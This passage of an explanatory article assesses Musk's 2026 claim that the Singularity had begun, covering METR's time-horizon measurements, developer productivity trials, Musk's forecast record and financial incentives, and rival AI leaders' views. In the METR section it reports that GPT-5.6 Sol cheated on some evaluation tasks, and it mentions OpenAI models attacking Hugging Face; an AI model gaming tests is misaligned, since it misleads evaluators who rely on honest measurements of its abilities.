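4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is a logistic one. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

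β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is one, so p is one half whatever β is. Metavert, reading METR's data file in October, gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, which together imply a β of roughly 0.77. The curve then predicts a gradual decline, with Opus 4.5 succeeding at 93% of ten-minute tasks and still at 41% of eight-hour tasks, which are well beyond its 50% horizon.

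A model that succeeds half the time on tasks near its horizon may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Retrying a failed task may therefore not help.

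METR's people also start each task with little context, as a new employee or freelancer would. A programmer who has worked on the same software for years would often be much faster, so a five-hour task on METR's scale might take them a couple of hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. In follow-up research, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it.

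### The figure for Opus 4.5

METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.5 by the time Musk posted, and it has since revised it twice.

| Estimate for Opus 4.5 | 50% time horizon | 95% error range |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
| Larger set of tasks, January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| After a correction in March 2026 | about 4.9 h | 2.7 to 10.4 h |

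The first range is so wide because METR had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more. In its January revision, METR (2026) raised that number to 31 and the total from 170 to 228. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had human timings, and the rest relied on estimates. In March, METR (2026) said that one of its settings had made the fitted curves slightly too shallow, which modestly inflated the horizons of recent models. It also found that one person's time on a task could easily be triple or a third of the task's true length.

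"Nearly five hours" is therefore a reasonable summary, but the true figure could easily be three hours or ten. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were systematically wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend seems much more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

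METR's numbers don't clearly show a jump in November. Between GPT-5 in August and Opus 4.5 in late November, the horizon rose from 138 minutes to 289 on the original tasks, a factor of about 2.1, and from 214 minutes to 320 on the larger set, a factor of about 1.5. METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days on the larger set, predicts a factor of about 1.8 over those three and a half months. Opus 4.5 was therefore somewhat ahead of the trend on the original tasks and slightly behind it on the larger set, and the error ranges are wide enough to allow either. This fits well with Willison's "invisible line", because ability could have risen at about the usual rate and still passed the point where programmers were willing to hand over a whole job.

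The usual rate was already fast, and it had been rising. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days when measured from 2023 and every 89 days when measured from 2024. In August 2025, before the new models appeared, ryan_greenblatt (2025) judged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps. METR has compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, and found that the exponential fitted much better. But that comparison covered only models released up to March 2025, so it can't settle whether growth has become faster than exponential since then.

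A tenfold increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the models of 2025 look better, because they had to cover most of that harder stretch.

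### What has happened to the horizon since?

Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours in April, with an error range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, because so few of them are that long. In June, METR (2026) could give no firm number for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

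On 20 November, METR released a new version with much longer tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon has grown to about eight times that of Opus 4.5 in a year.

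METR also added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on those. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models heavily on work that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics, which probably explains why they have improved most there.

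Coding agents may do much worse on ordinary work than on tidy tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style projections with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam extrapolates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. His ratios put the horizon on real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The 26.7 hours is converted from scores on another index, not measured by METR, so the comparison could be off by a lot. But only an enormous error would close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

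### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure how AI affects speed without asking people to guess how long they would have taken without it. METR ran its first one from February to June 2025. 16 experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% *longer* with AI, with an error range of 2% to 39%. On average, the developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points.

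The agents of late 2025 were much better than the tools in this trial, so its result is out of date. The trial was also narrow. In comments that Willison published, one of the researchers accepted that some skills might come only after hundreds of hours with the tools, which the trial could not address. The trial still gives a reason to doubt people's own reports of how AI affects their work, because participants who had just worked with and without it got the direction of the effect wrong.

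METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, which means they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both error ranges include no effect. The trial started three months before Opus 4.5 came out, so at least some of the work used older models.

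METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so the developer works 1.9 times as fast. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the researchers see no gain. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while waiting, so it was unclear how many hours a task had taken.

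Studying only the work that people choose to give to agents has the opposite bias. METR (2026) examined a month of Claude Code records from seven of its staff, using a language model to estimate how long each job would have taken by hand. It warned that the time savings probably overstated the overall benefit, because such records leave out work done without AI.

### Where the extra code went

Programmers may write code faster without their company producing more software. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records of code changes, meetings and project progress from 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams.

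The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared the change in each firm's work after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't yet adopted it. The difference measures AI's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. They argue this is plausible because legal checks, security approval and pilot schemes delay some firms much more than others for reasons unrelated to growth.

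After firms adopted coding agents, they added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are batches of changes that a colleague has to approve. Older AI assistants, which mostly suggest code as a person types, had much smaller effects. But neither kind of tool led to a statistically significant rise in completed tasks or projects. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They checked for signs that tasks had simply become bigger and found none. They also found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI.

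Code review seems to account for much of the missing gain. Colleagues took longer to approve changes, left more comments and sent more of the code back for revision. This resembles Musk's spreadsheet argument, in which a few cells that people still calculate by hand slow down all the rest. It supports his view that the bottleneck exists, but reviewers were also catching problems, so removing them could make the software worse. The data end four months after Opus 4.5 appeared and include firms that adopted much weaker agents, so later agents may well have done better. The data also measure adoption at the level of the firm, and many programmers at those firms may hardly have used the tools.

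### What Holz's holiday showed

Holz's projects avoided nearly everything that limited the measured gains. He was working for himself, so no colleagues had to approve his code and he could decide when a program was good enough. Personal projects are often small and new, whereas the developers in METR's first trial were changing large programs they already knew well. If an agent failed, Holz could describe the job differently or drop the idea. A gain of under 12% at a typical firm is therefore no reason to think he exaggerated when he reported a very large speed-up.

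Holz's post is good evidence that, by January 2026, someone with technical skill and little time could finish programs he would otherwise never have started. It is weaker evidence of how valuable those programs were, for the same reason METR separates speed from value. Holz also wrote that he could "sense the limitations", though he was sure that nothing would be the same again.

Even the best agents of that winter failed at about half of the five-hour tasks in METR's tests, and those were mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking. Holz used the agents for his own projects, so his experience couldn't show whether they were speeding up AI development.

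Musk would have had a better case if he had pointed to the trend. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours, it would reach about 34 hours after a year, close to the working week that METR's November update reportedly found. Someone who extrapolated the trend in January would have been roughly right about what agents could do by December. But the horizon had been growing at a similar pace since 2023, so the trend gives no particular reason to think that anything new began over that Christmas.

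## Are Musk's AI forecasts reliable, and what did he stand to gain?

Musk offered little evidence with his January posts, so many readers could judge them only by his record and motives. He has made dated predictions about AI since at least 2014, and in those whose dates have passed, he usually expected too much too soon. He also runs companies whose value depends heavily on investors' expectations of AI.

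### His forecasts and how they turned out

In the table below, a forecast counts as missed if its deadline passed and Musk later placed the same event in the future. This test is generous to him because it doesn't depend on his critics' opinions. But his announcement that something has happened isn't enough to count as a hit, since he would be judging his own forecast. If he gave a range of dates, the forecast stays open until the last one.

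| When he said it | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" from AI within five years, ten at most | November 2024 | Too vague to score |
| June 2017 | AI better than people at everything, "closer to 2030 to 2040" | End of 2040 | Open |
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
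| May 2022 | AGI, most likely by 2029 | End of 2029 | Open |
| July 2023 | "Digital superintelligence" in five or six years | July 2029 | Open |
| November 2023 | AI smarter than the smartest human in under three years | 29 November 2026 | Disputed |
| March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | Missed |
| March 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than all humans combined by 2029 | End of 2029 | Open |
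| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human "around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Grok discovers new technologies by the end of 2026 | End of 2026 | Open |
| July 2025 | Grok "almost certainly" discovers new physics within two years | July 2027 | Open |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human at the end of 2026 or in 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity in about five years | Early 2031 | Open |
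| March 2026 | Agreed that AGI would come in 2026 | End of 2026 | Open |
| July 2026 | AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years | Mid-2031 | Open |
| 31 August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | AGI will be Grok 5 | None given | Too vague to score |

Four of the forecasts that can be scored have come due. Three were wrong and one is disputed. This is a small sample, and two of the misses are practically the same forecast, made in March and April 2024. Electrek's claim that Musk had been wrong about AI breakthroughs "every single time" is too harsh, because most of his forecasts are still open. He also said "probably" in some of them, and forecasts that are only probable will fail fairly often, though all three clear misses were in the same direction.

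Musk posted the 2014 warning as a comment on the website Edge, and International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that it was later deleted. He wrote that AI was advancing at close to an exponential pace and that people without direct exposure to companies like DeepMind had no idea how fast. A risk can be real even if nothing happens, so it is hard to say what would have proved his warning wrong.

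In 2017, Musk forecast that AI would outdo people at everything between 2030 and 2040, which looks considerably more plausible now than it did then. He was responding to a survey of more than 350 researchers, whose answers pointed to the 2050s or later. Musk replied that extending progress in a straight line would give 2060, whereas "progress is exponential", according to International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?* His forecast put the milestone at least thirteen years away, and he has rarely predicted such a long wait since.

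In July 2020, Musk told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, as The Independent reported. That forecast, made before ChatGPT, is his clearest miss. He then became more cautious for a while. In 2022 he thought AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and in July 2023 he said he would be surprised if there was no digital superintelligence in roughly five or six years, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*.

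Musk also gave a definition in that conversation, which he seldom does. International Business Times quotes him as saying that such an AI is "smarter than any human, at anything", though not necessarily smarter than everyone combined, which he called a high bar. If that is what he meant by "unequivocal super intelligence" in November 2026, then his 2023 forecast was at least a year and a half too late. Few of his critics would accept that, but he can't consistently claim both that superintelligence has arrived and that his forecasts have been about right.

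### The forecast that came due in November

Musk made the disputed forecast on 29 November 2023, in an on-stage interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin. In the transcript from Rev (2023), Sorkin reminds Musk that he has admitted to overstating how quickly things will happen, then asks how soon AGI will come. Musk checks that they mean AI smarter than the smartest human at anything. He then says that AI is "less than three years" from being able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology.

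The three years ended on 29 November 2026, a week after Musk announced superintelligence, so by his own account his forecast was right.

Whether he really was depends on how one reads his list. He joined the three examples with "or". If any one of them is enough, he has a decent case, since an AI that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is doing work at least as hard as much invention. If AI has to be better than the best person at *anything*, it must also be better at writing the novel and at every other kind of intellectual work. His own forecast then weakens his case, because on 31 August he was still predicting AI that could do anything digital at a superhuman level. Such AI could have arrived in the three months that remained, but he has not said what changed.

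Musk's two forecasts for Grok in July 2025 are easier to check in principle. R&D World quotes him as saying he would be "shocked" if Grok had not discovered "new technologies" by the end of 2026, though that term could cover almost any useful program. His forecast of new physics within two years is a better test because physicists would argue about it in public.

### How fast do the deadlines move?

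Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compared Musk's forecast of April 2024 with his forecast of 31 August 2026 and concluded that Musk had simply moved the date from 2025 to 2027. The forecasts are similar enough to compare, although the first was about AI "smarter than any one human" and the second was about AI that is superhuman at everything that "doesn't require shaping atoms", which excludes plumbing and surgery.

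Slippage is the change in the deadline divided by the time between the two forecasts. A result of 0 means Musk kept to his date, 1 means the event was as far away at the second forecast as at the first, and a negative number means he brought the date forward.

| Forecasts compared | Time between them | Change in deadline | Slippage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter than humans: July 2020 to August 2026 | 73 months | 29 months later | 0.4 |
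| AGI, then smarter than any one human: May 2022 to April 2024 | 22 months | 48 months earlier | about −2 |
| Smarter than any one human: April 2024 to January 2026 | 21 months | 12 to 24 months later | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Smarter than any one human, then superhuman at anything digital: April 2024 to August 2026 | 29 months | 24 months later | 0.8 |
| Smarter than all humans: April 2024 to July 2026 | 27 months | 27 months later | 1.0 |

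The last row is the least flattering for Musk. In April 2024 he said that the computing power of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI smarter than all of humanity was about five years away. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he told The Economist the same thing in July. He seems to use "five years" to mean "fairly soon" rather than any particular date.

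His forecasts about AI smarter than one person are harder to dismiss. Between April 2024 and August 2026, his predicted date slipped by about ten months for every year that passed, so it came only two months closer each year. At that rate, the 16 months he gave in August would take about eight years to pass, and such AI would arrive in 2034. Starting from the 2020 forecast, the same calculation gives late 2028. These estimates aren't worth much, because changing the starting point moves the result by six years and the forecasts in between did not slip steadily.

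*Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that Musk had previously expected full AGI in 2029 but had become more optimistic, partly because the chip shortage was easing. Marcus's open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, quotes Musk's reasoning that the amount of computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months, and that there were also many software breakthroughs.

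Hardware would have grown about 50-fold by the end of 2025 if it grew tenfold every year, or about 200-fold if it did so every nine months. Musk did not explain why either increase should be enough to produce an AI smarter than any human. The increase needed could have been 5-fold or 5,000-fold. Predicting the date requires knowing both how fast hardware is growing and how much is needed, and he seems to have guessed the second.

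If his announcement of 22 November was correct, though, the April 2024 forecast was nearly eleven months late, and the wait was about one and a half times as long as he predicted. That is fairly good for a forecast about a new technology, and plenty of forecasters erred in the other direction. If superhuman digital AI arrives only at the end of 2027, the wait will have been a little more than twice as long as he predicted. The rest of his record is similar. Morris notes that the Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, came out more than two years late and that a flight to Mars planned for 2024 had slipped to 2029.

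Musk's record on self-driving cars is worse. By Electrek's count, he promised every year from 2019 to 2025 that Tesla would deliver full self-driving by the end of that year. When Electrek published its article in early 2026, Tesla had about 30 robotaxis in Austin, which still carried safety monitors.

Unlike these forecasts, "We have entered the Singularity" is a claim about the present, which a poor forecaster can still describe accurately. But Electrek also gives an example of Musk being wrong about the present. In January 2026 he said the design of Tesla's AI5 chip was "almost done", six months after he had called it "finished". If he can be that wrong about a chip his own engineers were designing, his opinion that the world has entered the Singularity deserves some caution.

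### A Singularity before superhuman AI

Musk's forecast of 31 August, like the one he made at Davos, is hard to reconcile with his earlier posts. He had declared the Singularity in January and again in July, yet he still expected superhuman digital AI to come later, by the end of 2027.

This would be a contradiction if "the Singularity" meant that AI surpasses people at all intellectual work, but not if it means that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which Chalmers thought could start well below human level. The forecast also fits the reading in which events become unpredictable, although making any forecast is in tension with that reading. An economic explosion could also start early if AI were already doing enough of the work. Musk told Diamandis that AI could do half or more of white-collar jobs, and moving from half to all of them might well take until 2027.

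"By the end of next year" is also a latest date, so an arrival in November 2026 doesn't contradict it. A statement he made in between is harder to reconcile with that arrival. *马斯克放话* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that on 14 September someone on X asked Musk how close Grok 4.8, a model then in training, would be to AGI. He replied that AGI would be Grok 5. AGI is usually expected to come before superintelligence, and Grok 5 had not been released. Musk may have meant only that Grok 5 would be his own company's first AGI. Otherwise, his statements imply that the world went from having no AGI to having unequivocal superintelligence in ten weeks, a remarkable change that he left unexplained.

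### The bets he did not take

Several people have offered Musk money if his forecasts came true. The first offer followed his 2022 forecast of AGI by 2029. Marcus proposed a bet of $100,000, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and other experts took the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, set out the terms. An AI would count as AGI if it could do at least three of these five things:

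1. Watch a film and say accurately who the characters are and what drives them.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to someone who is not an expert.
5. Take any proof from the mathematical literature and turn it into a form that a computer can check.

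Kevin Kelly, a writer who helped found the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet online next to the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. The World Summit AI conference offered to host a debate, but Musk did not respond to either offer.

Musk might have done well to accept the bet. AI systems can now convert very long published proofs into a form that a computer can check, so the fifth test may already be met or close to it. The fourth depends on how strictly "bug-free" is interpreted, since human programmers don't reach that standard either. A robot cook still looks distant, but Musk would need only three of the five, and he would have until 2029. This is the bet he seems most likely to win, and it is attached to his more cautious forecast.

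Marcus made his second offer in April 2024, proposing to bet Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo covered the offer at the time. Damion Hankejh, an investor, then offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't take that bet either. He would have had trouble winning it, since at Davos three weeks after the deadline he still described such an AI as something to come.

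Marcus made a third offer, again of $1 million, after the forecast of 31 August. On 2 September he wrote that Musk had not replied, though Musk had had only two days to do so.

Musk didn't accept the bets, but the sums are too small for that to show he doesn't believe what he says. To someone with a trillion dollars, a million is what ten cents is to someone with $100,000, so he has no financial reason to accept a bet he expects to win or to avoid one he expects to lose. Accepting would also have given a persistent critic a great deal of publicity. The bets are more useful for their terms, because Marcus and his colleagues wrote down in 2022 what they would accept as AGI, and Musk has not done the same for the Singularity.

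Marcus's larger complaint in September was that journalists report a chief executive's predictions without checking how the last one turned out. His example was a report in The Information about Musk's plans for humanoid robots. It repeated predictions of a billion robots, five times as productive as people. Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called the idea a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. Marcus named an exception, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, who had challenged Musk in an interview.

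That criticism seems right, but it applies to Marcus too, and his predictions need as much checking as he wants for Musk's. He has staked his reputation on AI falling short, much as Musk has on its succeeding. Marcus wrote that AI had solved approximately none of the ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out two months after that article.

### What Musk stood to gain

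Musk founded xAI in July 2023. By April 2024, according to Morris, he was trying to persuade investors to invest billions at a valuation of up to $18 billion. On 6 January 2026, two days after the reply to Holz, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. In early February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. SpaceX listed its shares in the United States in June. Ingham reports that the listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire, although his fortune had fallen below a trillion dollars by late July.

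At almost every stage of 2026, Musk had a new financial interest in public opinion of AI. Investors valued xAI in January, SpaceX's owners valued it again in February, and from June the public could buy a stake in it.

He also had a stake in Tesla, whose market value Electrek put at roughly $1.5 trillion in early 2026, when its car business was shrinking. Tesla delivered 1.63 million cars in 2025, 9% fewer than the year before, while the Chinese carmaker BYD sold 2.26 million electric cars. Tesla's revenue fell by about 3% to $94.8 billion, its first annual decline. Its market value was therefore nearly 16 times its 2025 revenue, or about $920,000 for every car it delivered that year.

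Electrek argues that such a valuation makes sense only if Tesla is really an AI and robotics company, and that Musk has to keep investors believing this while sales fall. It treats the Singularity posts and his claim that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI" as part of that effort. Marcus agrees about the motive and says that Musk's forecasts always err in the direction that helps his share price.

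Electrek also points out a conflict between Musk's companies. He told Tesla's investors for years that Tesla would lead in AI for the physical world, then founded xAI and began moving AI staff and resources there. Some Tesla shareholders sued him over this. According to Electrek, xAI told its own investors that it would build the AI for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. If so, some of the future profits that justify Tesla's share price might go to xAI's owners instead.

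The argument is a plausible account of Musk's incentives, but neither Electrek nor Marcus shows that his posts affected the share price. Electrek says that Tesla's shares had mostly moved sideways for three years, a period in which Musk made several of his boldest forecasts. It also says that such claims help the share price "at least temporarily". That may be true, and one could test it by comparing Tesla's shares with the rest of the market in the hours after each post.

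The timing of the January posts is also weak evidence of a financial motive. A company can't raise $20 billion in two days, so the investors had presumably decided before Musk replied to Holz. The merger and the listing were still ahead, but a five-word reply in early January would have done little to prepare for them. A financial motive is more plausible for the November post, because by then SpaceX had public shareholders and owned an AI company.

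The reply to Holz did not promote anything of Musk's either. It mentioned no company, and it answered praise of AI coding when the tool programmers were praising most was Claude Code, a competitor's product. Two days later he called Grok 4 "primitive". In September, according to 凤凰网, he rated Grok 4.7 as roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 5.0 but not to the newer 5.1, and said it might take until Grok 4.9 to match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He probably would not have volunteered that if he cared only about selling Grok.

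A weakness of this reply is that excitement about AI in general raises the value of every AI company, including those that are behind. An investor who believes the Singularity has begun will want to own several. Praise for a rival's product is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it would be in, say, the car industry.

His statements before 2023 are better evidence. He was warning about the speed of AI in 2014 and made his most premature forecast in 2020, three years before he founded xAI. He had something to gain even then, since Tesla was selling self-driving software and in 2017 he announced Neuralink as a way for people to keep up with AI. But on the day he launched xAI, when he had good reason to promise quick results, he predicted superintelligence in five or six years. Four months later he said under three. If he were choosing dates to impress investors, the shorter forecast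 would probably have come first. Enthusiasm probably explains his forecasts at least as well as salesmanship does.

A motive makes Musk's claim less informative, because he might have said the same thing whether or not it was true, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose someone thought in early January that there was a 10% chance that the Singularity had begun, by whichever definition they preferred. If Musk was certain to announce it if it had begun, and 80% likely to announce it even if it hadn't, his post should raise their estimate to about 12%. If Electrek is right and he would have posted regardless, their estimate should stay at 10%, but his motives give them no reason to lower it.

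## Who agreed, who disagreed, and on what grounds?

Musk's word is weak evidence on its own, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all made similar-sounding claims. They disagree with him, and with one another, about what has begun. The timing of each statement also matters, because most of the well-known objections date from the summer of 2026, a few months before AI helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

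### The first reactions

Some people quickly agreed with Musk, including Diamandis on *Moonshots*. *The Singularity — It's Here* (2026), a February column in The Observer, a student newspaper at Notre Dame, declared that humanity had reached "the point of no return". That is gloomier than Musk's claim, which was about being unable to see what lies ahead, a prospect he mostly looked forward to.

Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (11 January 2026) quotes the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia arguing that constant talk of the end of the world scares people away from investing in safer and more useful AI. According to TechRadar, Huang also said that nobody currently had any reasonable ability to create a "god AI", and that he did not want one to exist. He was criticising pessimists, not replying to Musk, but if he thinks nobody can build such a system,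 he presumably doesn't think an intelligence explosion is under way.

That winter, two of Musk's competitors described big changes in other terms. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 January that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought the impact of AI's exponential progress was beginning. On 13 February he told an interviewer that "we are near the end of the exponential". SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* explains that by "end" he meant the endgame, in which AI reaches the top of every test based on human ability, rather than a slowdown. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had a longer timeline and expected a renaissance after a shakeout of 10 or 15 years.

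### Altman's four versions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word "singularity" a year before Musk's posts. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it could be about the idea that we live in a simulation, or about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in AI's takeoff happens. Under the second interpretation, he claimed only that the critical moment was near, in either the past or the future.

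In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main reason was that people could now use AI to do AI research faster. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and acknowledged that it was different from an AI rewriting its own code without help. He expected the change to feel manageable because people would come to take each new wonder for granted. He predicted that in the 2030s they would still love their families and swim in lakes, even as intelligence and energy became "wildly abundant".

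In this version, Altman expects rapid progress without a visible break in ordinary life. He also forecast that systems that could "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first forecast was right, but the second has yet to be settled.

Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, thought that new AI research supported Altman's claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine when, by default, it very clearly would not be. Marcus called Altman's essay self-contradictory. He may have meant that Altman referred to an event horizon, which is a sharp boundary, but also wrote that the Singularity "happens bit by bit".

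On 25 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Altman told the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that he also said he was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what came after superintelligent AI. He did not say what had changed since his essay.

*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman later said "we are on the eve of the singularity" in a podcast episode released on 6 December. If he meant both remarks literally, he went from saying the Singularity had begun to saying it was about to begin, during the four months in which the evidence for it improved most.

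He may have been talking loosely, but his other remarks in December suggest a reason. He wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how fast and how far AI can improve itself, because he wasn't very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if a company pushed "the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). This implies he thought nobody had pushed it yet. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also wanted to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people could still understand it and make good predictions. That only makes sense if they still can. Wanting such a limit is hard to reconcile with having passed an event horizon eighteen months earlier, at least if that means being unable to see ahead or turn back.

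### Hassabis's foothills and Amodei's exponential

On 19 May 2026 Hassabis closed Google's developer conference by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." He later told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that there had been some debate about ending the show that way, and that to him the Singularity "means the era that we're in". That definition doesn't fit the metaphor well, because someone in the foothills has not started up the mountain.

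He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029. So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. He also admitted choosing "a little bit provocative" words to get governments and economists to prepare. In June, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills in 2026. He thought AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, which would mean about a decade if the Industrial Revolution took about a century.

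Hassabis therefore disagrees with Musk about whether we have entered the Singularity. Marcus called "foothills" the safer word, and it is, partly because it is hard to refute. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, Hassabis can still say we are in the foothills and that this stage is lasting longer than he expected. His predicted date for AGI is a much better test of whether he is right.

Amodei avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential". He gave his reasons in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He took "the Singularity" to mean that a superior intelligence would solve almost every scientific and practical problem at once and transform the world within seconds or days. He thought this was wrong, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", because someone still has to build the hardware and cells take time to grow however clever the biologist is. Some discoveries also depend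 on earlier ones, so researchers can't make them all in parallel.

He still thought powerful AI could speed up biology tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He was open to even more progress over a decade, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in a single year.

Vinge thought that the human era might end within a day or two of the triggering event, so Amodei was attacking a view that someone had held. But neither Musk nor Altman has claimed anything so sudden, and Amodei's argument doesn't apply to slower versions of the singularity. In the mathematical sense, "exponential" implies slower growth than "singularity", but Amodei may expect something faster than exponential growth, because he also thinks that AI's ability to build better AI could "supercharge" economic growth.

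In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the trend linking computing power to AI ability lasted another year or two, the result would probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That means roughly between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so his forecast could be proved wrong sooner than Hassabis's. In 2024 he thought such AI could come as early as 2026, though he allowed that it might take much longer.

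### "None of them has actually defined what they mean"

Marcus made this complaint shortly after Altman's July remark. It is a fair criticism of Musk and a mostly fair one of Altman, who has used four different phrases without saying how they differ. Sanders makes the related point that the Singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

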